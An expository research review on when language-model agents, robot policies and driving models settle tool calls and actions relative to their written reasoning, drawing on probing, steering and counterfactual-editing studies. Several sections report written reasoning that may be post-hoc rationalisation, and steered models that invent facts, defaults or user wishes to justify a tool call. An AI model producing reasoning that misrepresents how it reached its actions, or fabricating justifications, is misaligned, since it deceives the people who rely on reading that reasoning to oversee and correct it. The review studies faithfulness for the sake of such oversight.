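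Wu and colleagues also tried to steer an argument value directly, by changing "Tokyo" to "Paris" in Gemma 3 4B while keeping the weather tool. The argument didn't change in any of 30 trials. But they edited only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written the tool's name. If they used the last layer, as in their main experiments, the edit could not have affected the city. Even an edit in an earlier layer would compete with the word "Tokyo" in the request, which the model can still read when it fills in the argument. The failure therefore doesn't show that argument values lack a direction of their own, and the researchers note that they did not test an edit at the argument's own position.

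Attention measurements in the same model suggest that it chooses the tool's name first and looks up the city in the request later. At the last token of the prompt, attention to the word "Tokyo" peaked around the middle of the network and had almost vanished by the last layer, while attention to the tool names rose late. This evidence is only correlational.

### Where argument values come from

No published study appears to trace an argument value all the way from the request to the written call. Gong and colleagues leave arguments out of their analysis, and the most direct attempt in the work on tool vectors, the Tokyo experiment, failed. It is therefore unknown whether a model uses the same mechanism to copy a city from the request as it does to supply "nearest hospital" when the request names no destination.

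Invented details cause problems for agents in practice. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 9,595 tool calls that coding agents made on false assumptions about their environment. More than 85% involved files or Python names, such as a file that did not exist. Such a call can fail even if the agent chooses the right tool and its arguments are well-formed. When the agents recovered, they typically took three steps and used 22,400 tokens before retrying without the false assumption. In 30.3% of cases, they never retried the call.

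Activations contain some signs of bad calls, but existing detectors don't assess the arguments separately. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) describes a classifier that reads a model's last layer and identifies hallucinated calls with 72.7% to 86.4% accuracy, depending on the model. It leaves closer analysis of the argument text to future work. Wu and colleagues found that a model is more likely to choose the wrong tool when a request is about equally similar to two tool vectors. This signal separated wrong choices from right ones with a score between 0.61 and 0.78, where 0.5 is chance, though each model made only 13 to 61 errors. The signal also doesn't show whether a call to the right tool contains a wrong argument, such as the wrong city.

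A model can fill in a numeric argument by copying a number from the request, calculating it or falling back on a common value. To convert 100 dollars to euros, it can copy "100", but for "tomorrow at half past three" it has to work out a date and a time. Research on arithmetic, such as Sutter and colleagues' test of a carrying feature, concerns numbers that a model calculates and doesn't show how it chooses among these methods.

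Researchers could study the simplest case with two weather requests that are identical except that one names Paris and the other Tokyo. They would let the model write each call up to the quotation mark before the city, then patch activations from the Paris run into the Tokyo run, one position and layer at a time. If patching the city's position in the request changed the model's output in early layers, and patching the position just before the argument changed it in later ones, the results would show where the model retrieves the value. Repeating the test with a request that names no city would show whether the model uses the same positions and layers to fill in a default value.

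## Tool decisions that can be read before the written reasoning

For their main experiments, Gong and colleagues switched written reasoning off, so the model had to choose between calling a tool and answering as soon as it had read the prompt. Many agents instead write out their reasoning, often for hundreds of tokens, before acting. If the text determines the action, a person could read it and correct it before anything happens. But the model may already have made its choice, in which case correcting the text might change nothing. Results from experiments on tool calls, conversations and robots differ on whether the choice comes before the text.

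### A probe before the first word

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on requests where the model either calls a tool or doesn't. Their main benchmark, When2Call, mixes requests that a listed tool can handle with requests that the model should answer directly, ask a question about or decline. Their second benchmark, built from a collection called BFCL, mixes simple tool requests with requests that no available tool fits.

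The researchers let each model reason and act as usual. They recorded its activations at nine points, from just before the reasoning to just after it, and trained linear probes at each point to predict whether the model would call a tool.

Before the first word of reasoning, the best probe scored above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The score dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and rose to nearly 1 by the end. The early probe agreed with the probe at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can encode a choice of action before they write out their reasoning, and they ask whether some of the text is just for show.

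### What the prompt gives away

A probe can predict a decision that the model hasn't made yet if the prompt shows which decision is likely. Suppose 50 of 100 requests come with a suitable tool, and the model calls a tool in 45 of those and in 5 of the others. A probe that detects only whether a suitable tool is available would predict 90 of the 100 decisions correctly, even if the model made every decision at the last word of its reasoning.

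Both benchmarks contain clues of this kind. Some When2Call prompts list no tools at all, and the two halves of the BFCL test come from separate collections, which may differ in style as well as in the right action. A classifier given only the words of the prompt would show how much can be predicted from these clues alone, but the main results don't include that comparison.

Gong and colleagues found that a probe on Qwen3-8B could distinguish execution requests from analysis requests with a score above 0.9 at layer 1. The tool-call marker didn't clearly lead in the logit lens until layer 27. The high early score therefore reflected the wording of the user's request, before the model had done most of its computation.

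*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that, before the model writes anything, a linear probe can also read whether a task requires a tool. A model can represent this fact about the task and still make an unnecessary call. The paper's method uses the probe's result to choose an opening sentence for the model's answer, such as a statement that the model can solve the task without a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%, so many of the calls had been unnecessary. It also shows that an opening sentence can change what the model does next.

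### A choice that becomes readable late

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) did include a text-only comparison, with a very different result. Its model, Qwen3-8B, follows a conversation between several people and decides whether to speak or stay silent. It should speak, for example, when the group has accepted a wrong fact. Mendi and Bent compared cases within each type of situation, because a probe trained on the whole dataset could succeed by recognising where a conversation came from.

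| What the classifier receives | Score for predicting the decision |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt only | 0.631 |
| Activations before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Activations 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Activations at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |

The activations were barely more informative than the prompt until at least three quarters of the way through. Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a version of the model to output its decision without reasoning. A probe read that version's decision at the end of the prompt with a score of 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the prompt's words alone. So a probe can find an early decision in this task when there is one.

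Before the reasoning model wrote anything, a probe could identify which of five types of situation the conversation contained with 50.6% accuracy, against 20% for guessing. By the end of the reasoning, the probe's accuracy had fallen to 33.5%. Mendi and Bent suggest that the model first recognises the situation and then uses the reasoning to work out what to do about it.

These figures come from 196 shortened conversations. On full conversations, the activations before the reasoning contained a modest signal beyond the prompt's words, so the decision is sometimes present at that point. The score at the end of the reasoning is also hard to interpret, because the model has usually written its conclusion by then and the probe may be detecting that text.

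To test whether the content of the reasoning matters, Mendi and Bent cut it off partway and asked for a decision. Many decisions changed. Even more changed when they replaced the missing text with neutral filler of the same length, because this model almost always speaks when it lacks proper reasoning. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought the decisions back towards the original ones. The content had a reliable but modest effect, much smaller than the raw number of changed decisions would suggest.

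The difference between the two studies may come from their tasks. It is often obvious whether a request matches a listed tool, while the right moment to interrupt a conversation is hard to judge. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) supports this explanation with questions that have a fixed answer. Across five models, probes applied before the reasoning predicted the model's answer with scores of at least 0.988 on questions about anachronisms, but only 0.688 to 0.878 on logical deduction. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on logical deduction, which is consistent with the lower scores because a model that needs the text to find its answer can't have the answer beforehand.

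### The final choice and the next word

A probe applied during the written reasoning may predict the model's final tool choice only because the model is about to write the tool's name. Just before the model writes that name, its activations must contain whatever produces it.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the candidate the model was about to name and the other to predict its final answer. They gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles with several candidate answers and kept only the puzzles it went on to solve. They took activations from just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it hadn't yet named the right one. The first probe was right 96.6% of the time, against a baseline of 23.4%. The second was right only 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing. Results were similar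 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer appeared, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before.

In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the activation before one wrong candidate's name with the activation from before another candidate's name. The model then wrote the other name in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, about as often as without any edit. The name the model was about to write was therefore largely separate from its eventual answer.

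Han and colleagues also found a case where the model's final answer was easier to read than the next option it would mention. When Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with its normal reasoning switched on, the probe for its final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points, and the probe for the next letter it would mention beat its baseline by 23.0. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe was 40.2 points above its baseline. This experiment differed from the puzzle experiment in its model, task, positions and type of probe. Han and colleagues tried to vary these separately, but some of the probes failed to train, so they don't know which difference matters.

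This problem hardly affects the probe that Esakkiraja and colleagues applied before the reasoning, because the next words there are usually an opening such as "The user said", whatever the model later does. It does affect their near-perfect scores at the end of the reasoning, where a tool call may come next, and the late rise that Mendi and Bent found. The dip at 5% might have a similar cause if the activations there mostly represent the next few words, but nobody has tested this.

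### Steering the choice and its justification

Esakkiraja and colleagues also tested whether the early signal influences the action. Much as Gong and colleagues did, they built a tool-call vector, here from activations recorded just before the reasoning in cases with and without a call. They added or subtracted it on 100 new requests per direction. These are the shares of decisions that flipped at the highest strength:

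| Model and benchmark | Written reasoning | Calls suppressed | Calls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | On | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | On | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | On | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | On | 58% | 79% |

The control was a direction of similar size from an unrelated task, in which a model judges statements true or false. Steering with it flipped no decisions.

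In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool sets the volume. Normally, the model explains that it can't play music. With steering, it notes that the tool only adjusts volume, reasons that the user may want the song and that it has no other tool, and then sets the volume to 100.

Two other language models compared the reasoning with and without steering. On When2Call, they agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of them, the model invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it. When steering suppressed a call, the reasoning more often became long and hesitant. For example, the model gave the user's failure to name the state as its reason for not searching for a hair salon in Pleasanton.

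The written reasoning may have led to the tool call, although Esakkiraja and colleagues describe it as rationalisation. All these requests had originally ended without a call, often because no tool fitted or some information was missing. Any argument for a call would therefore probably have to invent something, whether the model wrote it before or after choosing.

The experiment provides even less evidence about when the model decides. The researchers computed the vector from activations before the reasoning, but they applied it while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote, so it could change even a decision made at the last word of the reasoning. The vector could also make the early sentences favor a call, and those sentences could then lead the model to make one. Steering worked better in Qwen3-4B with reasoning than without it, which is odd if the choice is already fixed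 before the text begins.

The strength of the steering is another reason for caution. According to the paper's formula, the highest setting moved Qwen3-4B's activations by twelve times the average difference between cases with and without a tool call. Steering only the last position of the prompt would be a better test of an early decision. Researchers could then fix the model's original reasoning word for word and see whether the action still flipped.

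### Editing what a robot writes

Some robot policies also generate text before they move, and researchers have edited that text directly. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) introduced a version of OpenVLA that describes its plan, the objects it detects and the robot's state before it acts. Its success rate was 22 percentage points higher than that of OpenVLA trained on the same robot data, and 34 points higher from an unfamiliar camera angle.

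*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) found that policies trained with written reasoning can keep their improved performance when they skip the reasoning at test time. Learning to write about the scene may therefore improve the policy's internal features, so better performance doesn't prove that the robot follows the text. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning *functional* if it improves performance and *faithful* if it reflects how the policy chooses its action.

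Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested whether the text affects the motion of DeepThinkVLA, a policy with 2.9 billion weights that writes a short text before every ten commands. They changed the names of objects in the instruction, in the text or in both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". The tests used LIBERO's ten goal tasks, where only language tells the robot what to do. Each row covers 600 episodes:

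| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names swapped | 76.5% |
| Names swapped | Written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Names swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

With the wrong instruction, correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points, and all ten tasks improved. Since the image and the instruction were the same in both conditions, the reasoning text must have affected the motion. The researchers had predicted that success would end up 5 to 15 points below normal, but it was 38 points below.

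The correct text also named the goal ("Turn the knob on the stove"), so it worked as a second instruction as well as reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that the policy's text affects its actions, but not that the reasoning steps in it matter. Trinh and colleagues also note that correct text both removes a wrong goal and supplies the right one, and that testing an empty text would separate the two effects.

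Other tests of the same policy are hard to reconcile. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), which introduced the policy, reports that replacing the reasoning text with placeholders hardly affected success, while replacing it with random text greatly reduced success. The paper attributes this to the policy following coherent text when there is some and relying on the image when there isn't. But in *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), the robot succeeded in 89.0% of attempts with correct reasoning, 90.0% with gibberish and 91.0% with no text. Removing the text changed 18.6% of the actions, but editing particular claims, such as where an object was, didn't move the arm the way the new text implied.

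The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. When Trinh and colleagues swapped the names in the text on other groups of tasks, where the scene reveals more of the goal, success fell by only 3 to 6 points. But task choice doesn't explain why random text was harmful in one study but not in another.

### Cars that explain their steering

In driving, the text often describes a manoeuvre, so researchers can compare it with the path the car plans. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four driving models and measured how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the shift caused by a harmless paraphrase. The table gives the remaining shift as a percentage of the shift from blanking the cameras:

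| Change to the text | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 19.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 0.2% |
| Decision rewritten | 8.3% | −0.7% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 14.5% |

Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning had no more effect than paraphrasing it, but a wrong decision in the reasoning clearly changed the car's path. A test that only deleted the reasoning would have missed this influence. AutoVLA, by contrast, was affected more by missing text than by the text's content. Rewriting the text had little effect on ORION, possibly because its planner receives an internal summary instead of the written words.

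Manalu and colleagues call the link between text and action weak, but blanking the cameras is such a drastic change that even a fifth of its effect can matter. For Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which could put a car in the next lane if the shift were sideways.

When AutoVLA's unedited reasoning mentioned going left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5, this was true in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA's text may not control its steering, because the model also receives a driving instruction that could determine both the text and the path. The Alpamayo-1.5 result is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it looks, because the model's reasoning often describes a small nudge around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left on a road bending right may still end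 up on the right.

Training can also improve a model's driving without improving its written reasoning. Foutter and colleagues had a person compare 200 pairs of outputs from an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the paths were often closer to those of expert drivers even when the reasoning was no better, or worse. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that training driving models without written reasoning hardly affected their planning scores, while removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them sharply. That information may already contain most of what a planner needs for the next few seconds, in which case written reasoning would add little on an ordinary road.
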